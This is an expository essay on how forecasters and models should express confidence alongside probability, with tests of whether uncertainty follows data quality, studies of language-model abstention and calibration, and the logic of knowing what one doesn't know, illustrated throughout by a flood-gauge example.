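Deciding whether to add a separate statement of confidence is harder, and two large institutions have tried adding one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of 66% to 100%, "very likely" as 90% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%. Confidence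 has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree.

Mastrandrea and colleagues write that readers shouldn't interpret confidence as a probability. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should instead describe the evidence and the degree of agreement without giving a probability or level of confidence. This avoids the ambiguity of the CDC's "Not Changing" label.

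Under the guidance, most findings should carry either a measure of probability or a level of confidence, but rarely both. Authors who give a probability should normally have high or very high confidence, and in that case they needn't state that confidence, so "likely" on its own implies good evidence.

US intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees them. It defines seven bands of likelihood. Analysts should also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of their sources. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, which differs from the definition in climate reports. ODNI approved the standards again in June 2023.

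Scientists who write for the IPCC do not always keep its confidence and likelihood scales separate. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked these scientists what range of probabilities fits "likely" or "very unlikely" when a finding has high or medium confidence. The IPCC guidance gives the same range in both cases, but the scientists gave wider ranges for medium confidence. In earlier interviews that Kause and colleagues cite, some IPCC authors treated the scales as interchangeable, while others took confidence as a judgement on the quality of the likelihood estimate.

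The scientists' wider ranges for "medium confidence" make sense, since poorer evidence usually leaves more doubt about the probability. But the term doesn't officially imply wider ranges, and these scientists write the reports. Ordinary readers probably don't distinguish the scales any better, although this survey didn't include them.

The intelligence agencies have had similar trouble. A National Intelligence University research paper (2024), based on information up to April 2019, describes senior officials confused by reports that gave likelihood and confidence in one sentence. The 2015 directive was meant to fix this by requiring separate sentences. According to the paper, disagreement continued, agencies kept issuing new guidance, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. This evidence comes from documents and complaints, not a controlled test of readers, but it suggests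 that separating the two statements wasn't enough.

The paper attributes much of the confusion to the fact that the same factors determine both likelihood and confidence. In the river example, the gauge's error alone moves the chance of a flood from 97% to 25%. The paper calls "almost certainly will invade" with "low confidence" a nonsensical combination. That is true of a forecast that rests on one poor source, because the poor source should have kept the probability well below "almost certainly". But even without a gauge, a forecaster can be almost certain that a river which floods once in a thousand days won't flood tomorrow. The combination can therefore make sense if "low confidence" refers only to today's data rather than to all the evidence behind the probability.

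A separate statement is redundant if the reader has to act immediately, can't get more data and will act only once. As in the example of the two coins, the weight of evidence behind a probability makes no difference to a single bet. A redundant statement can even do harm, because a reader may discount for poor data when the forecaster has already done so.

The statement becomes valuable when the reader can check something first. Suppose lightning has damaged half the gauges in the valley, so there is an even chance that this one has an error of 1.0 metre and an even chance that it still has an error of 0.2. The 1-metre gap between the gauge and the forecast raises the chance of a fault to 64%. The combined chance of a flood is then

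0.36 × 97% + 0.64 × 25% = 51%.

A town upstream might also have a 51% chance of flooding, because an accurate gauge shows the water almost exactly at its flood threshold. If flood barriers cost £40,000 and prevent £100,000 of damage, both towns should put them up if they have to decide now. But the first town can send someone to check its gauge. If the gauge is working, the chance of a flood is 97% and the town puts up the barriers. If it is faulty, the chance is 25% and the town should leave them down, since the expected loss is only £25,000. Checking lowers the average cost from £40,000 to about £30,000, so the visit is worth nearly £10,000. The same visit is worth nothing to the upstream town, which already knows its gauge is accurate.

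The first town would get only a hint of this from "51%, low confidence". It would learn what to check, and why, from "51%, or 97% if the gauge is working and 25% if it isn't". ODNI's standards come close to calling for such a statement. Under them, analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty and the indicators that would change it, and work with intelligence collectors to fill critical gaps.

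## How to test whether a model's uncertainty follows the quality of its data

The recalibrated gauge-blind flood model is perfectly calibrated over the whole record, but splitting the same 1,000 days by gauge status reveals large errors.

| Forecast | Gauge | Days | Floods | Share of days with a flood | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | Working | 200 | 180 | 90% | 12 points too low |
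| 78% | Failed | 50 | 15 | 30% | 48 points too high |
| 14% | Working | 600 | 60 | 10% | 4 points too high |
| 14% | Failed | 150 | 45 | 30% | 16 points too low |

These errors don't show up in the overall record because an error of 12 points on 200 days exactly offsets an opposite error of 48 points on 50 days.

A model is conditionally calibrated if its forecasts are calibrated within each named group of cases. Testing this here requires splitting the record by forecast as well as by gauge status, because comparing only the average forecast with the flood rate in each gauge group would reveal no problem. On the 200 days with a failed gauge, the average forecast is 30% and floods follow on 30% of days. The two figures also agree on the 800 days with a working gauge.

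The gauge-aware model passes the full test, but so does the constant forecaster, because its 30% is calibrated whether or not the gauge works. Its uncertainty never changes, so it can't follow the quality of the data. Passing a test of conditional calibration therefore doesn't establish that a model responds to data quality, though failing can show that it doesn't. A model that does respond should also make more informative forecasts when the data are good. The gauge-aware model's resolution is 0.12 on days with a working gauge and zero on the rest, while the constant forecaster's is zero on both.

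### How many cases and how many groups

If a forecaster correctly says 30% on n days, the observed frequency will vary around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / n). For 300 days this is 2.6 percentage points, so a gap of five points is about two standard deviations, the usual threshold for taking a gap seriously. But a forecaster that is five points off would cross that threshold only about half the time. Detecting an error of this size four times out of five takes about 660 days.

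Large errors show up much sooner. Suppose the model forecasts a 78% chance of flooding on ten days when the gauge has failed, and floods follow on three of them. If 78% were the true chance, the probability of three floods or fewer would be about 1 in 600.

These numbers apply to each combination of group and forecast value. If a gauge fails one day in five and the model spreads its forecasts evenly over ten values, collecting 300 failed-gauge days for every value takes about 41 years. Most tests therefore have to merge forecast values or pool many rivers, or else they can detect only large errors.

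Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. A stricter threshold of 0.25% per group lowers that chance to about 5%, but then a 50% chance of catching a five-point error requires about 770 days of data per group. It helps to choose a few groups before seeing the results.

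Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, made calibration by group a requirement for training. They were concerned with discrimination against groups of people, but the mathematics applies to any kind of group. A forecaster is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated on every group in a specified collection, which may include a huge number of overlapping groups. Their algorithm repeatedly finds forecasts that are too high or too low on average within some group and corrects them. Running it on the flood record, with "working" and "failed" as the groups, would turn the recalibrated gauge-blind model into the gauge-aware one.

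The number of groups matters less than their size. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' first bound, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the examples needed. Halving the smallest group's share of the population multiplies them by 64. They improve on this bound, but small groups still require many examples.

No forecaster can learn from a limited sample to be calibrated on every possible group, because one such group is exactly the days when the river flooded. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecaster was too pessimistic about her two sunny days. Her complaint is unfair because nobody could have identified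 those days beforehand. A fair test of whether uncertainty follows data quality likewise uses groups that the forecaster could have identified when it made the forecast.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for each case

Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach intervals to a forecast. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, which fits a model to half of the past cases and measures its errors on the other half. For 90% intervals, it finds a distance that covers slightly more than 90% of those errors and extends every forecast by that distance in both directions. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the intervals contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the model is.

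The average can hide the same problem as before. Suppose a river model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.19 metres when the gauge works and 0.5 metres when it has failed, which happens one day in five. The procedure adds a margin of about 0.42 metres on each side of every forecast. These intervals contain the true level on 97% of days with a working gauge and 60% of days with a failed one, which averages to 90%. Calibrating the two groups separately gives margins of 0.31 metres and 0.82 metres, and the intervals then contain the true level on 90% of days in each group.

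In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proves that this separate calibration works for any categories fixed in advance. His example is a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and he notes that both groups could object to the 5% figure. But he proves that the guarantee can't extend to every individual input without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee will usually have to give infinitely long intervals.

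Suppose a gauge reads 3.472 metres, a value that has never occurred before. Unless we make assumptions, the river might behave quite differently at exactly that reading than at 3.471 or 3.473, and no past data could rule this out. To guarantee coverage there, a method has to allow for any outcome. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur. In the flood record, for example, the gauge's signal and status have only four combinations, so each one can have its own calibration.

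Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. Issuing 99.5% intervals is a crude way to achieve this. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, at most 5% of that group's intervals would miss. If errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and guaranteeing coverage for smaller groups requires even wider ones. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to cover every group of that size without assuming anything about the data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) reviews ways around the problem, including guarantees for chosen groups. So anyone claiming that a model's uncertainty follows the quality of its data needs to specify which defects the claim covers.

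Forecasts can naturally be grouped by which inputs are missing. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) shows that filling in missing values and then applying conformal prediction preserves the guarantee of average coverage, whatever caused the gaps. But coverage still depends on which inputs are missing. In the paper's simulation with three inputs, coverage fell far below the 90% target when the most important input was missing, and further when another was missing too.

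They also work out how wide the intervals should be in a simple case, where the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise and everything follows a bell curve. If one input is missing, the shortest correct 90% interval has a width of

2 × 1.645 × √(b²s² + σ²),

where b is the weight of the missing input, s is the standard deviation of that input given the others, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose s and σ are both 1. Losing an input with a weight of 3 should make the interval 3.2 times as wide, while losing one with a weight of 0.1 should barely change it. A model that widens its intervals by the same amount for every gap will be wrong about most of them.

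When today's gauge reading is missing, Zaffran and colleagues propose finding the right width by hiding the gauge reading in the past cases too and measuring how large the errors are without it. The guarantee assumes that readings go missing for reasons unrelated to the weather, so it would not have covered the gauge at Hunt. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to gaps with other causes by reweighting the past cases.

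The number of combinations remains a problem because ten inputs can go missing in 1,023 ways and twenty in more than a million, and most of these will never appear in the data. Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) therefore offer three levels of guarantee in *Beyond Imputation*. Coverage can hold whenever one named input is missing, for each combination that occurs in the calibration data, and only approximately for other combinations. The guarantee for a named input is still an average, so intervals could have the right coverage over all days without the gauge but not on days when the rainfall radar is down too.

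### Comparing spread with error

Meteorologists use a related test for ensembles. They sort past days by the ensemble's spread and, at each level of spread, compare the squared error of the ensemble's average with the variance of its members. If the true outcome behaves like one more member, the two should match, apart from a correction of 2% for 50 members and 5% for 20. If days with a spread of 0.2 metres have a typical error of 0.5 metres, the ensemble is too confident on those days.

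A single day's forecast is very weak evidence, because a forecast with a wide spread can still land close to the truth. Correlating spread with error is also misleading. If a river is equally predictable every day, a perfect ensemble has a constant spread, which can't correlate with error.

To test whether a model's uncertainty follows the quality of its data, we can group forecasts by their reported spread, then compare the errors on good and poor data within each group. This would quickly reveal the problem with the river model that relied on its gauge's data sheet. That model reported an uncertainty of 0.19 metres, but its error was 0.86 metres.

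But it would do so only with an independent measurement of the river. The model gives the gauge most of the weight, so its estimate lies close to the gauge reading. Someone who checked the estimate against the same faulty gauge would find small errors and conclude that all was well. The independent measurement has errors too. If its error is 0.2 metres, an estimate with a correctly stated uncertainty of 0.19 metres will typically appear to miss by 0.28 metres.

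### Degrading the data on purpose

Days with bad data are often unusual in other ways too. Gauges fail in storms, and storms are harder to forecast, so wider uncertainty on those days might be a response to the storm rather than to the bad data. To change the data without changing the weather, testers take archived cases with good data and known outcomes, damage the inputs in steps, and run the model again.

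It isn't enough to check that the model's intervals widen when its data get worse, since a program that doubles every interval would also pass. The river example shows how much they should widen. The original forecast has an error of 0.5 metres, and the gauge gets steadily worse.

| Gauge error | Correct uncertainty | Error of a model that still assumes 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
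| 0.5 m | 0.35 m | 0.44 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.45 m | 0.86 m |
| 2.0 m | 0.49 m | 1.73 m |

For a good model, the correct uncertainty levels off just below 0.5 metres, because the model gradually stops using the gauge. The model that keeps relying on the gauge reports 0.19 metres throughout. The correct uncertainty depends on the model, since it should match the errors that the model actually makes. For a model that can't stop using a bad gauge, 1.73 metres would be the correct uncertainty in the last row, though its forecasts would be poor.

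A single bad reading can look normal, so testers also have to make sure the model could detect the damage, for example from scatter across repeated readings or an accuracy figure.

Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested how added noise affects the uncertainty reported by a model of a power transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. The model is a neural network that estimates the temperature of the transformer's oil, which determines how fast the insulation ages. It is "physics-informed" because its training penalises estimates that violate the heat diffusion equation. The researchers took four days of minute-by-minute data and added random noise to the temperature and load measurements, with a standard deviation of 2%, 4% and then 6% of each signal's maximum. The model's aleatoric uncertainty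 rose at each step on all four days, while its epistemic uncertainty stayed about the same.

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that this "indicates proper uncertainty calibration". The experiment supports the direction of the change, but it can't show that the uncertainty rose by the right amount, because the results are density plots with no calibration figures for each noise level. The model was also poorly calibrated before any noise was added. Its miscalibration area averaged 0.20, which means that the share of outcomes inside its intervals differed from the stated share by about 20 percentage points on average.

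The network takes only position and time as inputs, and the measurements affect it only through training. So the experiment seems to show that the fitted variance is larger when the training data are noisier, as the loss function requires. It doesn't test whether a trained model reports more uncertainty when new data are worse than its training data.

### Changing the label without changing the data

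A model's reported uncertainty may respond to a warning about the data rather than to the quality of the data. The two effects are hard to separate in ordinary records, where warnings usually match data quality. A two-by-two design separates them by testing good and bad data, each with and without a warning.

| Readings | Label | Uncertainty if the model assesses the readings | Uncertainty if it repeats the label |
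|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | "Reliable" | Low | Low |
| Consistent | "Unreliable" | Low | High |
| Contradictory | "Reliable" | High | Low |
| Contradictory | "Unreliable" | High | High |

The two mismatched rows distinguish the models. Many models will respond to both the readings and the label, and the design measures how much each affects the interval. Suppose the four intervals, from top to bottom, are 1.0, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0 metres wide. Changing the readings widens the interval by 0.8 metres whichever label is attached, and changing the label widens it by 0.2 metres.

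A forecasting model should use data-quality labels if they are usually accurate. The gauge-aware flood model depends entirely on its status flag, so it would fail any test in which it had to detect a fault without the flag. Users should know about this kind of dependence before they rely on a model for unlabelled data.

### Experiments with language models

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) ran the largest experiment here, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. Their EHQ-3000 benchmark has 3,000 questions that a model should usually decline to answer or answer with a qualification. Three quarters are about invented people and places, events after the model's training data end, or very obscure facts. For the other 750, the model receives a short invented document about finance, law, medicine, news or technology and is asked for a value that the researchers withheld.

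For 259 of the documents, Şenol and colleagues put the withheld value back and asked again, which gave 3,624 usable pairs across 14 models. The models declined or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present. They did both in 95.8% of pairs. This is strong evidence that the missing value caused the models to decline or hedge, because a model that always refused would also have refused when the value was present.

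The two-by-two table shows a weakness in the design. The documents mark each withheld value with the word "REDACTED", so the models may be responding to that word rather than working out that the document doesn't contain the answer. An easy way to check would be to delete the value without leaving a mark, or to leave the mark and give the value elsewhere in the document. The test also records only whether a model holds back, so it can't show how much a probability should change when data are partly missing.

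Models that did well on the document questions didn't reliably do well on the others. Of the 14 models, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on withheld values but tenth on invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on withheld values and first on invented entities. With so few models, the relationship between the two abilities is very uncertain.

Şenol and colleagues scored the answers with an automatic classifier. Two people who independently coded 560 responses agreed closely with each other but less well with the classifier, which understated restraint by about 14 percentage points. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat unreliable. The models also ran without extended reasoning, so the results don't cover the strongest systems as they are usually used.

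*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) is a much smaller study of confidence on a numerical scale. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial case descriptions in which a patient's memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether the information was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each case appeared with three versions of the prompt, for 135 trials. The main model tested was gpt-4.1-nano, the smallest in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family.

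After adjustment for the strength of the evidence, missing information lowered the model's confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting information had almost no effect. In one condition, with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and some signs of depression, the model was right in 4 of 9 trials (44%), but its confidence averaged 73%. Those nine trials come from only three case descriptions, so one or two odd cases could account for the result.

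Nazzal concludes that the model responded to missing information but not to competing evidence. His figures for each condition suggest a weaker conclusion. The results below combine these figures, leaving out the cases written to have no right answer.

| Information | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36 of 36 | 84% |
| Conflicting | 31 of 36 | 78% |
| Missing | 34 of 36 | 73% |

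Confidence fell when the evidence conflicted, but the adjustment removes most of this fall, because adding contrary symptoms also weakens the overall evidence. Conflict lowered confidence less than missing information did, even though it caused more errors. This comparison rests on few errors, with five from conflict and two from missing information.

The model's calibration got worse when information was missing, even though its confidence fell. It was already underconfident on clear cases, where it was always right but only 84% confident. With information missing, it was right 94% of the time but only 73% confident, so the gap between accuracy and confidence grew from 16 to 21 percentage points. The model would still have passed a test that checked only whether its confidence fell.

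The wording of the prompt also affected confidence. Naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them A and B lowered it by 3.2 points, two thirds of the adjusted effect of missing information. If researchers changed the data and the wording together, they could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

### Flu forecasts and revised counts

Each week, US health authorities publish the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, then revise it as late reports arrive. In *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States*, Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019) compared 22 models over seven flu seasons. They found that forecasts made from the unrevised figures tended to score lower when the later revisions were larger.

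This shows that poor data harmed the forecasts, but not that the models failed to allow for it. Even an ideal forecaster would score worse in weeks when its starting figure turned out to be badly wrong. Checking calibration separately for the weeks with large revisions would also be unfair, like the mayor's complaint about her sunny days, because nobody knew at the time which weeks those would be.

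Comparing regions is a better test. In one region, more than half of the first reports later changed by over half a percentage point, while in another fewer than 1% changed that much. A forecaster could learn this difference from earlier seasons. Other things being equal, its intervals should therefore be wider in the region with less stable reports, and they should contain the final figure equally often in both. If its 90% intervals covered 90% of outcomes in the stable region but only 70% in the other, the forecaster would be failing to account for a difference it could have learned.

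### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Researchers call it AUROC2 when it concerns confidence in one's own answers.

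The gauge-blind flood model is 90% confident every day, so its AUROC is 0.5. The recalibrated version reaches 0.56 and the gauge-aware model 0.63. No forecaster with the same inputs could do much better, because most of the remaining errors are due to chance. A low AUROC may reflect an unpredictable river rather than a poor forecaster, so comparisons of AUROC between tasks are unreliable.

Selective abstention relies on discrimination. The system withholds its least confident answers, and testers measure how often it is right on the rest. If the gauge-aware model withholds its 200 least confident forecasts, it drops exactly the days with a failed gauge, and its accuracy rises from 86% to 90%. The recalibrated gauge-blind model is least confident after danger signals. Withholding those forecasts raises its accuracy only from 84% to 86%, while suppressing every flood warning and leaving in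 150 forecasts based on a stale signal.

A model can decline more questions than another and still be less well calibrated on the ones it answers. In the EHQ-3000 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer 86% of questions and GPT-5.4-mini only 28%, but GPT-5.4-mini's confidence was slightly better calibrated on the questions each answered. The confidence a model reports when it declines is hard to interpret. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report zero if they gave no answer, but the typical model did so about a third of the time. Some reported 95% or more, apparently as their confidence in the decision to decline.

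AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks. Psychologists who study metacognition, or how people monitor their own thinking, therefore use a measure called meta-d′ that accounts for difficulty. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. If the evidence for each kind forms a bell curve, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed link between confidence and correctness if confidence were based on all the evidence behind the answers. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ near 1 means that little information is lost between answer and confidence.

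Nazzal estimates a d′ of 3.46 and a meta-d′ of 1.07 for gpt-4.1-nano, a ratio of 0.31. Taken at face value, this means the model's confidence carries much less information than its answers do. But the model made only seven errors, all on Alzheimer's cases. Because it made none on the depression cases, d′ would be infinite without a standard correction for zero counts, so the correction largely determines the ratio. Nazzal rightly calls the analysis exploratory. A newer model, gpt-5.5, made no errors at all, so there were no wrong answers for its confidence to distinguish from right ones. Testing stronger models this way will require harder cases.

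Even a ratio of 1 wouldn't show that a model detects bad data. If the model treats a stale river reading as current in both its forecast and its confidence, the two can agree perfectly even though the river has changed since the reading.

### A protocol

Someone who wants to check the claim that a model's uncertainty follows the quality of its data could proceed as follows.

1. Before seeing any results, name the defects the claim covers, such as a failed gauge or a report more than two days old, and the largest calibration error that would be acceptable. Arrange to check outcomes against a source that doesn't share those defects.
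2. Split the existing record by defect and by forecast. The claim is false if, with enough cases to rule out luck, the calibration error in any named group exceeds the limit. It is also false if the forecasts are no more informative with good data than with bad.
3. Damage good archived inputs in several steps and rerun the model. The claim is false if errors grow while the stated uncertainty stays flat, or if the two grow by clearly different amounts. It is also false if the uncertainty stays high after the good data are restored.
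4. Swap the quality labels while leaving the data alone, then change the data while leaving the labels alone. If uncertainty follows the labels and ignores visible contradictions in the data, the model doesn't assess its data, although it may still use accurate labels well.
5. Repeat the damage with a named defect that played no part in training or tuning. If the model fails here, the claim holds at most for the defects it was trained on.

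## What it would take to know that one does not know

A duty officer at a flood office may not know whether the upstream gauge is working. If she realises that she doesn't know, she can phone someone to check. She may also not know whether the dam above the town is sound, and if that question has never occurred to her, she doesn't know that she doesn't know. Taken literally, the phrase "knows what she doesn't know" applies to the gauge but not to the dam.

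Logicians write Kp for "she knows that p". She doesn't know whether p if neither Kp nor K(not p) is true. Negative introspection is the principle that whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it. In symbols,

if not Kp, then K(not Kp).

### Where negative introspection holds and where it fails

The principle always holds in the models of knowledge that economists use most. Suppose a status light shows the officer whether the gauge works, and a working gauge always reads correctly.

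| State | Gauge | River | States she can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | High | 1 |
| 2 | Working | Low | 2 |
| 3 | Failed | High | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Failed | Low | 3 and 4 |

The officer knows something if it is true in every state she can't rule out, so state 1 is the only state in which she knows that the river is high. In state 3 she can't rule out state 4, and she doesn't know that the river is high in either state, so she knows that she doesn't know it. The same reasoning works for any claim because the states form a partition, meaning that they fall into separate groups, and she can't tell apart the states within a group. She therefore knows the same things in every state she can't rule out.

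Suppose now that the gauge has no status light and sticks at "low" when it fails. In state A, the gauge works and the river is low. In state B, the gauge is stuck and the river is high. In state B, the officer is sure she knows that the river is low, but she doesn't know it, because it is false. She also can't know that she doesn't know it, because her beliefs would then be inconsistent, as Robert Stalnaker points out in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*.

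The groups now overlap. In state A, she learns from a working gauge that the river is low, so she can rule out state B, but in state B she can't rule out state A. The textbook *Logic 2* gives a more exotic example of the same asymmetry. We know that we have hands, but a brain in a vat that falsely believes it has hands doesn't know that it has none.

We could restore the partition by insisting that the officer can't rule out B even when the gauge works. Negative introspection would hold again, but she could never learn the river's level from a gauge that might be stuck.

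The officer also can't settle for knowing that she can't tell whether she knows the river's level. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, shows that under plausible assumptions nobody can know this about themselves. One version of the argument assumes that whoever knows something knows that they know it. If the officer knew the river's level, she would know that she knew it, and so she could tell that she wasn't ignorant. If she knows that she can't tell, she can therefore infer that she is ignorant. But then she can tell, which contradicts what she was supposed to know.

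### Never having considered the question

Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, build on a definition of awareness that they proposed in 1994. Someone is aware of p if they know it or know that they don't know it:

aware of p = Kp or K(not Kp).

A person is unaware of p if they neither know p nor know that they don't know it. Under negative introspection, anyone who doesn't know p knows that they don't know it, so everyone is aware of everything. A model of unawareness therefore has to drop negative introspection.

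But negative introspection can also fail when nobody is unaware of anything. By this definition, the officer with the stuck gauge is unaware of "the river is low", although she believes it. Modica and Rustichini exclude such cases with a symmetry condition, which requires anyone aware of p to be aware of its opposite too. The officer doesn't meet this condition, because she counts as aware of "the river is high" but not of "the river is low". There is no state in which she knows that the river is high, so she knows that she doesn't know it, and that makes her aware of it.

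In 1994 Modica and Rustichini proved that symmetry is too strong a condition for the usual logic. If whatever people know is true, they know what they know, and they draw all the standard logical conclusions, then symmetry implies negative introspection, which rules out unawareness. In 1999 they solved this by restricting the conclusions people can draw. Someone who knows that the river is high can't infer "the river is high or the dam has failed" unless they are aware of the dam.

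### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, reached a more general result without defining unawareness in terms of knowledge. Their model has a fixed list of states, and an event is a set of states from the list. They need only four premises:

1. *Plausibility.* Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
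2. *KU introspection.* Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event. The officer can't think "I am unaware that the dam might fail" without thinking of the dam.
3. *AU introspection.* Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. *Necessitation.* Everyone knows whatever is true in every state, such as "the gauge is working or it isn't".

Suppose that in some state the officer is unaware of dam failure. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it. Plausibility then implies that she doesn't know the claim "the officer doesn't know that she is unaware of dam failure". But by KU introspection this claim is true in every state, so by necessitation she does know it. This contradiction means that she can't be unaware of dam failure in any state, and the same argument works for any other event.

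Necessitation seems like the premise to reject, since few people know every logical truth. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues that unawareness itself violates necessitation, so necessitation can't count against the standard model, and proposes a revised version. Dekel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by replacing necessitation with a much weaker premise, that someone who is aware of an event knows obvious truths about it, such as "if the gauge has failed, it has failed". The result is nearly as bad, because anyone unaware of one thing is still unaware of everything and knows nothing.

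This modest premise has such strong consequences because a standard model identifies a claim with the set of states in which it is true. The obvious truth about the gauge is true in every state, and so is the claim about the officer's unawareness of dam failure. In the model they are therefore the same event, so she can't know one without knowing the other.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem requires the conditions on unawareness to hold in every state. Some states represent no real situation and serve only to describe what a person can't rule out. If the conditions need hold only in states that represent real situations, unawareness is possible, as they prove with a three-state model.

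They also prove a new impossibility result that avoids their own objection. It assumes that anyone aware of a claim's opposite is aware of the claim, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of each part. In a standard model, "the gauge has failed" is the same event as "the gauge has failed, and the gauge is working or it isn't". So an officer who is aware of the gauge failure is also aware of "the gauge is working or it isn't", which is true in every state. She is therefore aware of its opposite, the impossible event. That event is the same as "the impossible event happens and the dam fails", so she is aware of the dam failing.

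Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that standard models may work for two of these senses. But the new result is hard to avoid for the conceptual sense, because someone who can conceive of "it rains and the dam fails" can surely conceive of the dam failing. The conceptual sense is also the closest to the case of a program that has no variable for the dam.

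### Models that allow unawareness

*Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) surveys models that avoid these results by adding structure. In one such model, Fagin and Halpern (1988) list the sentences that a person is aware of in each state, and the person knows only what is on the list. The person can then know one sentence without knowing another that is true in the same states.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several lists of states, some more detailed than others. For the flood office, the detailed list would have four states, combining a working or failed gauge with a sound or broken dam. A shorter list would have only two states, one where the gauge works and one where it has failed. Whichever of the four states is the actual one, the officer considers only the two on the shorter list, where "the dam has failed" is neither true nor false. She can still know that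 she doesn't know whether the gauge works, so negative introspection holds for whatever she is aware of.

A running example in Schipper's survey shows how being unaware of a possibility affects a forecast. A firm is worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce this by $20, and a potential buyer knows that an invention might add $20, but neither has thought of the possibility the other has in mind. If each possibility has a 50% chance, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer at $110, so both are keen to trade at $100. Someone aware of both possibilities would value it at $100. The owner's and the buyer's probabilities are each sensible and add up to 100%, and nothing in them shows that a possibility is missing.

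### What a forecasting model leaves out

A forecasting model likewise spreads its probability over the outcomes that its variables can express. The gauge-aware flood model can report a missing reading, but it has no variable for the dam. Suppose the gauge signals "no danger" on a day when a crack gives the dam a 20% chance of failing, which would certainly flood the town. If the two causes are independent, the chance of a flood is

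1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

The model gives a 10% chance of a flood and reports that its gauge is working. Both outputs follow correctly from its inputs. The model represents floods, including those caused by a burst dam, but it doesn't represent dam failure as a cause, so the crack in the dam can't change the forecast.

A good record doesn't rule this out. Bradley (2011), in *Scientific Uncertainty*, imagines scientists who don't know that air pressure affects their thermometer. They would mistake a change in pressure for a change in temperature, but their ignorance does no harm if the pressure happens to stay constant. Likewise, the flood model can be perfectly calibrated over 1,000 days if the dam stays sound throughout.

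Reporting epistemic uncertainty doesn't reveal what a model leaves out either. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) distinguishes ambiguity, where people can list the possibilities but struggle to give them probabilities, from unawareness, where the list is incomplete. A second-order forecast can express ambiguity about a flood, but if the model omits a dam, widening the forecast's spread doesn't add it.

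Language models are different because they can write about dams without having a variable for them. If one leaves the dam out of a flood forecast, the omission is more like overlooking the dam than lacking the concept of one. Asking "what else could flood the town?" may be enough to get the dam mentioned, whereas no question would help the flood model.

### Partial remedies

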